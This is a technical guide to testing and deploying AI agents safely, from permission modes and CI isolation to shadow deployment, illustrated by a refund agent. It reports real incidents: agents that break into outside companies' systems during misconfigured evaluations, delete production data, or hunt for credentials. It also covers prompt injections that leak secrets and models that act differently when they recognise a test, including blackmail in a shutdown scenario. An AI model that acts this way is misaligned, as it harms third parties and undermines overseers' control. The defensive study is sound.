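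The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organizations. The model's task was to find secret information on another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside firm, Irregular, did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed.

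In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of that company's live data. In another run, a model published a harmful package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, a model that could not reach its assigned target searched the internet for alternatives and broke into one company's application.

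PocketOS's written rules were ineffective, but the false statement in Anthropic's prompt made things worse. The models had read that there was no internet, so they mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible but untested, and the list would still have been only an instruction.

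The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

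Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in what the model is disposed to do). By the end of August, it had changed its view. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes it as blaming operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured test that has no permitted solution.

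Nobody noticed the breaches for a long time. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by the end of July had detected anything. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and, WDEZ reports, kept external tests of unreleased models paused for several weeks. It has since added a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the program finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports new rules for outside testers and says 150 product engineers are moving temporarily to security work.

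Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test. It found that the model had not escaped its sandbox and that no real-world harm had resulted. Because the connection was part of the test's design, a check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong.

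### What each mechanism would have stopped

The table compares six ways of enforcing a boundary with four of these cases. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Mechanism | PocketOS | Replit and SaaStr | Opus 5 database | Anthropic's test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts or databases for each stage | Only with no production token within reach | Yes | Only if the agent had no production login | No, the targets belonged to others |
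| Short-lived credentials for each stage | Yes, the old token would have expired | No, both stages shared one database | Yes, if the task came with a test credential only | No |
| Workload identity that carries the stage | Yes, if Railway had required it for deletions | No, for the same reason | Not if the agent acted as the developer | No |
| Outbound network allow-list | Probably not, since one Railway address served both environments | No | Yes, if it listed only the test database | Yes |
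| Deletion delay | Yes, the volume would have been recoverable | Probably not | No, the tables went but the database remained | No |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Recovery only | Recovery only | Recovery only | No |

**Separate accounts** work because a credential for one account has no authority in another. Separating the databases applies the same idea on a smaller scale and would have saved SaaStr's records. The separation has to cover the files on the machine as well as the servers. PocketOS could have put staging in its own Railway account and still lost the database, because the agent searched beyond its task and would have found the production token in the same file.

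Accounts also protect only their owners. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its customer data or sensitive internal systems, which limited what the models could do to Anthropic but did not protect the three outside organizations.

**Short-lived credentials** protect against forgotten tokens. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived and stored on disk. If it had expired an hour after PocketOS last managed its domains, it would almost certainly have stopped working before the agent found it. Expiry would not have helped if the token had just been issued, because nine seconds is much shorter than any practical lifetime.

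Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps no token on disk and provides a fixed set of tools. The customer selects the workspaces it can access. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, as the Opus 5 case illustrates.

**Workload identity** replaces the stored secret with a signed statement of what a program is, such as "refund agent, shadow". The platform that starts the program issues this statement, which expires within minutes. The service that receives a request checks the signature and the stage before acting. A shadow agent cannot become a canary by finding a file or editing its own configuration, because it cannot produce the platform's signature.

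An agent can get around this in two common ways. If the service also accepts ordinary tokens, as Railway did, the agent can use one of those. And a coding agent on a developer's laptop typically runs under the developer's login, so the service treats its requests as coming from a person entitled to change production. The agent needs its own identity, with fewer rights than the developer has.

The receiving database can also provide a check. In the new version of Prisma, each database stores a marker of its current structure, and a planned change does not run if the marker differs from the one it was planned for. This would catch many changes sent to the wrong address. But test and production databases often have identical structures, so the marker would match in both. A marker that recorded the stage would better prevent confusion between the two.

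An **outbound network allow-list** names the destinations a machine may contact and blocks everything else. It is the only mechanism in the table that would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, but the companies believed the machines were already cut off from the internet. Anthropic accepts that it should have validated every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs during the tests. A list might not have been enough for OpenAI, because models that can find unknown flaws may find one in the software that enforces the list. Live monitoring would then be the next defence. The UK institute's test needed the internet, so a strict list would have defeated the test's purpose.

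A list that specifies only addresses can't separate stages that share one. Railway received requests about staging and production at the same address, so a list that let the agent manage staging would also have let the fatal request through. The shop would have the same problem if its payment provider used one address for test and live payments and told them apart only by the key.

**Deletion delays** protect against human mistakes as well as an agent's, and one could have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. They work only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. A 48-hour window that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, and a small company may have nobody checking over the weekend. Replit's window for a removed production database is seven days.

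Delaying the deletion of a whole volume also doesn't protect the data inside it from commands run in the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported losing data to such a command and asked the company to look for a disaster copy. The Opus 5 agent's command also ran inside the database. To prevent or undo such losses, the database itself would have to block the command or keep earlier versions of its contents.

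The shop could likewise hold the canary's refunds for an hour before sending them to the payment provider, so that staff could cancel a bad batch. Customers would hardly notice, since refunds usually take days to arrive.

**Backups** have to be stored where the agent's credential cannot delete them. Tom's Hardware reported another case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's website and a database holding two and a half years of records. The snapshots he had counted on as backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, and the developer has since added deletion protection and a periodic test that a restore works. He and Crane both got their data back only because the hosting company could recover more than they could. Developers can't count on that kind of recovery, and even a good backup doesn't undo a leak.

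The shop can combine several of these mechanisms for the refund agent's shadow stage. The candidate runs in its own account, under an identity that can read orders but can't change anything. Its machines hold no live payment or email keys, and their network allows connections only to the model's provider, the order database and the recorder that answers intercepted calls. If someone copies a payment key to one of these machines by mistake, the network still blocks the payment.

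The shop should test these layers one at a time, because one working layer can hide another that has failed. If a script on the shadow machine cannot reach the payment provider, the network block works, but the shop still doesn't know whether the shadow credential can issue refunds. To find out, an engineer has to try a refund with that credential from a machine that can reach the provider. The refund should be for one penny, on an order the shop placed itself, in case it goes through.

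## Local runs and continuous integration

Local, the first stage, can be the least contained of the five, although in principle it affects only the developer. A developer's laptop has usually collected logins for years. The developer may have signed in to the code repository, the cloud host and the payment provider, and the programs for these services often keep credentials on disk, where any program the developer starts can normally read them. By contrast, the shop can build its shadow machines from scratch and leave every live key off them.

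How much of this an agent can use depends on its tools. The refund agent has four, all connected to a fake store, and none of them opens files. The coding agent that helps the developer write the refund agent is more dangerous because it usually has a shell, which runs any command the developer could type. Giving it the shell in effect gives it access to everything the developer is logged in to.

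*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's log of incidents with its coding agent. Claude Code deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal by taking steps the user would not have approved.

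In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person or purpose. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists it among the threats to agents that run locally.

### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents offer a choice of permission modes, which combine two controls. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, in the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes them as separate settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also distinguishes them for Claude Code.

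| Type of access | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Manual: reads freely, asks before most edits, commands and network access | Read-only: inspects files, needs approval to edit or run commands |
| Plan only | Plan: explores and proposes, with edits normally blocked until the user approves the plan | Read-only mode also serves for planning |
| Write within the project | Accept edits: edits files and runs common file commands in the working directory | Workspace-write: edits files and runs routine commands in the workspace, with the network off by default |
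| Review by another model | Auto: a classifier reviews actions in place of the user | Auto-review: a reviewer agent handles eligible approval requests |
| Full access | Bypass permissions: almost everything runs without asking | Danger-full-access, with the approval policy set to "never" |

Modes in the same row can give different protection. Claude Code's accept-edits mode determines which actions need a prompt, but it does not confine a command the developer approves unless the developer also turns on the sandbox. In Codex's workspace-write mode, the operating system confines every command, along with any package manager or test program that the command starts.

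Even in plan mode, Claude Code runs planning commands without a prompt or a classifier check if a developer starts an interactive terminal session with full bypass available.

In both products, software outside the model enforces the limits, and Anthropic says prompt instructions do not change them. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if the file would turn on auto or bypass mode, so a project downloaded from the internet can't raise the agent's permissions that way.

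Read-only access does not protect secrets. Claude Code has an optional setting that requires approval for reads outside the project, and Codex users can make particular files unreadable. Keeping live payment keys off the laptop is safer than either option.

Claude Code's starting mode now depends on whether someone is present to approve tool calls. Interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance. For CI, Anthropic suggests a sixth mode, which runs only tools on a fixed list, and it reserves full access for isolated containers and virtual machines. *Running Codex safely* describes stricter rules for OpenAI's own use of Codex, which exclude full access and require approval for unfamiliar network destinations.

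### What approval prompts achieve

Manual mode relies on the developer as the last check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93 per cent. Neither rate proves carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

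The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also sells the product it compared them with. Still, its usage data suggest that many developers don't want to be asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

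Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

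Weak review would be expensive for the shop, which plans to have staff approve refunds above £500. The earlier limit of £10,000 a day on expected loss was based on staff catching every wrongful request above £500. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, and all 20 wrongful requests a day were for £2,000, the expected daily loss would be 20 × £2,000 × 0.864, or about £34,600. Shop staff checking refunds may have a different catch rate from software testers clicking through commands, so the shop should measure its staff's rate before relying on their review.

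People seem to engage more when they review a whole plan than when they approve single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something to judge, though many plan rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than safety decisions.

Sandboxes and narrower permissions can both reduce how often an agent asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cuts prompts by 84 per cent, but notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions, such as access to one folder, 3.5 times as often when the software offered them. "Always allow" then applied to that folder instead of the whole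 tool.

In auto mode, a classifier approves actions instead of a person, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production.

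None of these methods ensures that an agent keeps to its task. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. The paper also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software that learns permissions from them could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

### Outsiders' text, stored secrets and automatic runs

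An agent running in CI usually has nobody to ask for approval. GitHub Actions, a widely used automation service, starts a workflow when a chosen event occurs, such as someone reporting a problem (an issue) or proposing a code change (a pull request). Many teams now put agents in these workflows to label issues, review changes or investigate failed tests.

*GitInject* (2026) explains why running an agent in a CI workflow is risky. The agent has to read text from strangers, inherits the workflow's access to the repository and its secrets, and can send information out, for instance by posting a comment. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Automatic runs increase the risk because an attacker can start the agent at any time and nobody is watching.

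In an attack disclosed in April 2026, a researcher put an instruction in a pull request title, and Anthropic's security-review agent posted its own API key as a comment. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that the same method worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured how common such openings are. Their program, which traces text from outsiders through a workflow, reported 519 possible vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows that use AI. The researchers confirmed 496 of them as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. Of 1,033 reusable AI components they examined, only 21 had an explicit control over who could start them. The potential harm from the exploitable vulnerabilities ranges from a wrong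 label on an issue to an attacker running shell commands.

They distinguish two routes for an outsider's text. It can enter the agent's prompt and redirect the agent's tools, or it can influence the agent's answer, which a later script then trusts. A workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository had both routes. An agent read the title and body of each new issue, and a script applied the labels the agent chose. In such a workflow, the agent may never use the dangerous tool itself. If the refund agent only wrote an amount to a file and an accounting script paid it, taking away the agent's refund tool would achieve little.

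Strangers can't open issues in the shop's private repository, but text they write can still reach its CI machines. A sensible team turns difficult complaints into test requests, including the one with a false claim that a manager had approved a £900 refund, and CI runs the agent on them every time someone edits a prompt. The CI machine holds only a test payment key, so the agent can't pay out real money even if it acts on the claim.

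### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has published a detailed design for GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in CI, which entered public preview in June 2026. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, and GitHub's software converts the description into a workflow with separate stages and permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has.

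Suppose an outsider reports a bug, and the agent's job is to reply. GitHub first checks whether that person may trigger the workflow and cleans the text, for example by removing control characters and links to unapproved sites. The agent then runs in a container with read-only access to the repository, and a firewall limits which domains it can contact. The agent reaches its language model through a separate proxy, which holds the key. Another program holds the keys for the agent's tools.

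When the agent tries to post its reply, the tool only records the request. After the agent finishes, a detection job uses another model to check the recorded requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. The job has no write permission, and the workflow stops if it finds a threat. Otherwise, separate jobs carry out the requests, each with permission for the type of write it performs. Fixed rules also cap the number of writes. The default is one comment or one new issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

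The fixed rules are probably more dependable than the detection job. The detection model reads material that the attacker may have shaped, so clever wording could mislead it as well as the agent, while a limit of one comment applies whatever the material says. But the rules don't cover whether a permitted comment is a good idea. An agent with access to private files could put a customer's address in its one public comment, and a filter that searches for keys and tokens would probably miss it.

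The design also has a practical drawback. Coding agents rely on compilers, scripts and other programs on the machine, and reinstalling them inside the container would be slow and require more network access. GitHub instead gives the agent mostly read-only access to the host's files and hides selected locations. This is convenient, but someone has to choose the right locations to hide.

The refund agent could use the same arrangement. It would request refunds without holding a payment key, and a separate program would check each amount against the order before paying. But the agent emails the customer after the refund, and the refund has not yet been made when the request is recorded. GitHub's agents receive an identifier that confirms only that a request was recorded, and they can make a later request depend on an earlier one. The shop could likewise make the email depend on the refund, so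 that no customer would be told of a refund the provider had refused to send. If the email failed after the refund succeeded, the refund would stand, because the design does not reverse completed actions.

### Substitutes for real tools

A test needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. The four common substitutes differ in cost and in the mistakes they expose.

| Substitute | How it answers | What it can reveal about the refund agent | What it misses |
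|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | Returns the same prepared answer each time | A wrong order number or amount, or a call that breaks a limit | A second refund for the same order |
| Replayed recording | Returns a saved answer from the real service | Misreading of real formats and error messages | Anything outside the recorded sequence |
| Simulator that keeps state | Updates a test database and answers from it | Duplicate refunds, or an email about a refund that failed | Behaviour of the real service that its developers did not know about |
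| Tool imitated by a language model | Invents a plausible answer | Trouble with situations nobody thought to program | Errors that depend on exact, consistent records |

If a refund succeeds but its confirmation is lost, an agent may see a timeout and issue the refund again. A **fixed stub** can return the timeout and then a success, but it keeps no ledger, so the test passes unless it also counts the calls. A **simulator** does keep a ledger, which would show £80 refunded on a £40 order.

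Stubs are still useful because they are fast and always return the same response. If a test suddenly fails, the cause is either the agent's configuration or its natural variation. A stub that rejects everything above £50 is enough to test what the agent does when it reaches the canary limit.

**Recordings** are more realistic but brittle. An agent's arguments vary from run to run, so it may make a request that has no recorded response. The shop can match refund requests on order number and amount and ignore the wording of emails, but the matching must not be so loose that a £400 refund gets the response recorded for a £40 one. The shop also has to remove customers' details from the recordings and record them again when the payment provider changes its service.

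τ-bench (2024), by Yao and colleagues, is an example of a simulator with state. It includes a retail setting in which an agent handles orders and returns while a language model plays the customer. The score depends on whether the database at the end matches the correct result, so the agent can reach it by different routes. This suits the refund agent, whose sequence of steps varies. But comparing the final database does not catch an agent that read 40 other customers' orders on the way. Jin and colleagues make a related criticism of standard agent benchmarks, which measure success at the task but do not fully capture whether the agent stayed within its authority. The shop's tests should therefore check the list of calls as well as the ledger.

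ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known early work on using a language model to imitate tools. GPT-4 simulated the tools from written descriptions, so the researchers could test an agent without building the tools themselves. GPT-4 also invented situations likely to cause a failure, and another model judged the results. Human reviewers considered 68.8 per cent of the failures found with these 2023 models to be ones that could happen in reality.

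Later work combined these methods. StableToolBench (Guo et al., 2024) replaced a benchmark's unreliable online services with saved responses, and used a language model to simulate any that were missing. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to simulate both the user and the tools while testing another model for bad behaviour.

An imitated payment service could present the refund agent with unexpected cases, such as a partly completed refund or a complaint about the wrong kettle. It might also have no record of a refund it confirmed three steps earlier, so a test could fail because of an error in the imitation rather than in the agent. Such tests are therefore better for finding problems than for deciding whether to release. When a test reveals a real failure, the shop can rebuild the case in its simulator and run it on every change.

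One run of each test is not enough, whatever the substitute. If a change makes the agent pay twice in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 29 runs. Running every test 29 times on every change would be expensive, so the shop might do so only for tests that involve moving money.

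### When the agent recognises a test

A pass is weaker evidence if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In an experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the good behaviour in their tests may have depended on the model recognising a test.

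*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at an invented company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

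The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model said rather than assigning the belief at random, so something else in a run may have affected both the judgement and the behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo's evidence of causation is stronger. Both studies also depend on what the model writes, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

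According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo, an outside tester, saw so much awareness of being tested in an early version that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These studies used scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, which most refund tests don't do. An agent that misreads £40 as £400 will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. That suspicion matters more in tests of restraint, such as whether the agent refuses the £900 refund or leaves alone a live key that someone forgot in a file.

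A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than usual. It may behave better if it thinks the test is of its honesty, but in Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, models that believed nothing was real attacked real companies. So the shop can't correct for test awareness by assuming that its agent will always be a little worse in production.

### Whether to tell the agent its stage

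Developers should tell an agent where it is running and which database is live, so that it has less to guess about what its actions will affect. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about an action's reach among the causes of dangerous actions, such as mistaking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

An agent told that it is in CI may behave differently than it would in production, which is a reason to hide the stage from it. The label can also be wrong. If a wrong setting connects a "test" run to the live payment account, an agent that believes it is being tested has less reason to be careful. The opposite error, telling an agent in a test that it is in production, usually causes only some needless caution.

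An agent needs to know which stage it is running in if it has to choose between environments. Coding agents often do. A coding agent may have to change the development database and leave production alone, so it needs accurate names for both and credentials that make a mix-up harmless. The refund agent calls one refund tool, and the shop's software determines where the request goes, so knowing the stage would not help it decide whether to refund £40 for a broken kettle.

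The shop can therefore give the refund agent the same instruction in every stage: treat each tool call as if it will take effect. This is true as an instruction even where the ledger is fake, so the shop does not have to lie to the model. GitHub gives its agents similar guidance, telling them that their recorded calls request real actions and are not previews. (Its optional staged mode, which does only preview them, is closer to shadow deployment.)

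The agent can still guess that it is in a test environment when nothing labels it as one. Clues include customers named Test User, orders numbered from 1 and a payment provider that never declines a charge. The shop can make the tests more convincing with realistic invented orders and ordinary failures, but it shouldn't copy real customers' data into CI.

The team can also measure how much the label matters. Suppose it runs the £900 request 200 times with the usual instruction and 200 times with an added sentence saying this is a test. If the agent refuses in 180 of the first set and 196 of the second, the sentence has raised the refusal rate from 90 to 98 per cent, and the lower figure is the safer guide to production. If the two rates are equal, the agent may be unaffected by the label, or it may have recognised the test in both sets.

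## Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the refund agent works on copies of live requests, whereas CI tests it only on requests the team chose. Software intercepts the agent's writes, and the existing system still decides every case.

### One request, handled twice

The complaint about the kettle arrives at 10:00. The shop's application gives it a number, passes it to the incumbent as usual and puts a copy in a queue for the candidate. Because of the queue, the customer never waits for the candidate and isn't affected if it crashes.

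The candidate has the model, prompt and tool descriptions that it would have in production. When it asks to read the order, the application passes the call to the live database with a read-only credential. When the candidate then requests a £40 refund, the recorder, the program that handles intercepted calls, stores the tool's name, the order number, the amount and the time, and sends nothing to the payment provider. The recorder should also apply the canary stage's limits, so that it refuses a £60 request just as canary would.

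The model needs a result before it can continue, so the recorder has to return one. Suppose it reports success. The candidate then writes an email to the customer, which the recorder also intercepts, and ends with a reply that the application stores without sending.

A separate program later matches the two runs by request number. If the incumbent also refunded £40, the runs agree. As in the CI tests, the program should compare the resulting changes rather than the order of the calls, and it shouldn't require two emails to match word for word.

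This assumes that the shop can sort its tools into those that read and those that write. That is easy for the refund agent's four tools, but many real tools do both. For example, a tool that opens a complaint might return the customer's history and also create a case for staff. If the recorder intercepts the call, the candidate doesn't get the history, but if the recorder lets it through, staff get a duplicate case. The shop would have to split the tool into one that reads and one that writes before running the candidate in shadow.

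### Traffic mirroring and GitHub's Scientist

Copying requests is the easy part of shadow deployment, and ordinary web services have long had software for it. Istio is a program that routes traffic between services, and the *Mirroring* section of its documentation shows how to send every request to version 1 of a service and a copy of some or all of them to version 2. Istio adds "-shadow" to the host name on each copy and discards version 2's responses.

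Version 2 otherwise runs normally, and Istio does not stop it from writing to a database or calling a payment provider while preparing its response. Its programmers could make it skip such steps by writing code that checks for the label on the host name.

A closer ancestor of agent shadowing is Scientist, a Ruby library that compares two pieces of code inside one program. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) explains that the company built the library while replacing the code that controls access to repositories. Its engineers did not trust tests alone, because live data contains errors that nobody thinks to test for, and users come to rely on the old code's behavior. Scientist runs the old and new code on the same live input, in random order, and returns only the old code's answer. It records any difference in results, errors or running time. The engineers then investigate each mismatch, and sometimes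 find the bug in the old code or in the data.

GitHub warned engineers not to run Scientist on code with side effects. A new version that writes to the same database as the old one, or clears a cache, can change what real users get, so GitHub used the library only for read operations. The README for version 1.6.5 adds that teams often run an experiment on only some requests, so they can't rely on the new code's writes happening every time. It suggests writing to both the old and new systems, then using Scientist to compare them on the next read. The shop can't do this with refunds, because writing to two live payment systems would refund the customer twice.

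The refund is also the decision the shop most wants to test, so the shop can't follow GitHub and test only reads. Intercepting the refund removes the danger GitHub warned about, but it creates a problem because an agent uses the response to its refund request to decide what to do next. Scientist's users did not have this problem because the functions they tested returned one answer and stopped.

### After the first intercepted write

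In shadow deployment, an agent can produce an alarming log by checking that a refund has gone through before telling the customer, even though this check is good practice.

| Time | Event | Refund shown on the live order |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The candidate reads the order | £0 |
| 10:00:05 | The candidate requests £40, and the recorder answers "success" | £0 |
| 10:00:09 | The candidate reads the order again to check | £0 |
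| 10:00:12 | The candidate concludes that the refund failed and requests £40 again | £0 |
| 10:00:20 | The incumbent issues the real refund | £40 |

The log now contains £80 of refunds on a £40 order. In production, the second reading would have shown the refund, and the candidate would then have written its email.

The candidate might also request the money twice in production if the shop's order system takes a minute to display a new refund, because it would still see £0. The shop therefore has to find out how quickly a real refund appears on an order before it dismisses double refunds in the log as a product of the shadow set-up.

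Many payment systems prevent duplicate actions with idempotency keys, which the software engineering blog appropri8 (2026) recommends attaching to every action that changes something. Each key labels one intended action, such as the refund of a particular order on a particular day, and the receiving system carries out only one request with that key. If production uses such keys, the recorder should apply the same rule and count the second £40 as a retry. This corrects the total but not the rest of the run, in which the candidate may still write to the customer about a problem that never existed.

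The incumbent's actions can also mislead the candidate. If the queue is slow and the candidate starts at 10:01, it reads the order, finds £40 already refunded, and tells the customer that her money is on its way. The log contains no refund request, so the comparison program reports a disagreement where there may be none. The same delay can hide a fault in a worse candidate. One that would have misread the price and refunded £400 sees the existing refund, requests none, and appears to have correctly avoided a duplicate.

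Both effects can occur in one run. If the candidate requests £40 and the incumbent, taking a stricter view of the damage, pays £25, the candidate sees a £25 refund on its next read. It may decide the payment fell short and request another £15. The log then shows £55 of refunds on a £40 order, a sequence neither agent would have produced alone.

A shadow conversation diverges from the live one even when neither agent writes to a database. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that a parallel call never affects what the user does next. If the incumbent asks the customer for a photograph of the kettle and the candidate would have refunded her at once, her next message contains a photograph that the candidate never requested. The post recommends showing the candidate's output to a few real users, and claims that even the smallest such exposure is better than the most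 detailed shadow run. That claim is too strong for the shop, since a shadow run can reveal a £400 refund without anyone paying it. The post makes an exception for agents with side effects and suggests replaying whole conversations for them instead.

How much this matters depends on how early in a run the first write comes. The refund agent usually reads an order, issues a refund, sends an email and perhaps edits a record, so it makes its most important decision before any divergence. A coding agent may edit a file in its third step and spend the next hour building on that edit. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) combined 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners and found that 68 per cent of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Ten steps can still include several decisions after a write.

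### Four ways to answer an intercepted call

The shop can end the run at the candidate's first write, falsely report that the write succeeded (with or without adjusting later reads to match), or let the candidate write to a copy of the data.

| Response | What the shop can judge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first write | The decision to refund, and the amount | No evidence about the email, the record edit or any later step |
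| Return a made-up success | The whole run, with doubts about everything after the first write | Later reads contradict the reported success |
| Simulate later reads consistently | The whole run, as far as the simulation is right | Code for every way in which one tool's write affects another tool's reads |
| Run against a copy of the data | The whole run, including the shop's own rules | Storage, stale records and a second store of customers' data |

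**Stopping** the run at the first write gives the cleanest evidence, because everything in the log happened before the candidate's environment diverged from the real one. It also uses the least compute, since the model does no further work. But if the candidate edits the customer's address before issuing her refund, the run ends at the edit and the shop never learns how much the candidate would have refunded.

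A variation is to reset the candidate to the real state at each step. The example program for shadow validation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds a new observation from live measurements for every decision, runs the new controller on it, and compares the result with the production controller's action, so the effects of the new controller's earlier choices never accumulate. This suits equipment that makes a stream of similar decisions. For the refund agent, the shop would give the candidate the incumbent's steps so far and have it propose only the next one. The shop would find individual bad choices, but not a mistake that grows over several of the candidate's own steps.

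**A made-up success response** is easy to program, and small libraries exist for it. *Crate agent_shadow_mode*, the documentation for a Rust library, describes a wrapper that records the intended call and returns a placeholder without running the real function. In its example, a real card charge would return the status "charged", while the placeholder returns "shadowed". Programmers choose the placeholder, and for an agent it should have the same fields as the payment provider's response, including a plausible refund number. A model that reads "shadowed" may retry, apologise to the customer or infer that its calls aren't real.

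The recorder also shouldn't always report success. If the real provider declines one refund in 50 because a card has expired, a recorder that never declines won't show how the candidate handles about 400 customers a day, assuming it tries to refund all 20,000. The recorder could decline refunds at the same rate, but it can't identify which cards would fail, so the candidate and the incumbent would then disagree on some requests only because the recorder's responses differed from the real provider's.

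**Simulating later reads** removes the contradiction in the table of times. The recorder keeps a list of the changes that the candidate has proposed in this run. When the candidate reads the order, the recorder fetches the live version, takes out whatever the incumbent did for the same request, and adds the candidate's own changes:

refund shown = live refund − incumbent's refund + candidate's intercepted refund

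If the incumbent paid £25, the candidate would see 25 − 25 + 40, or £40, and would have no reason to top it up. It would still see changes by others, such as a warehouse worker marking the kettle as returned.

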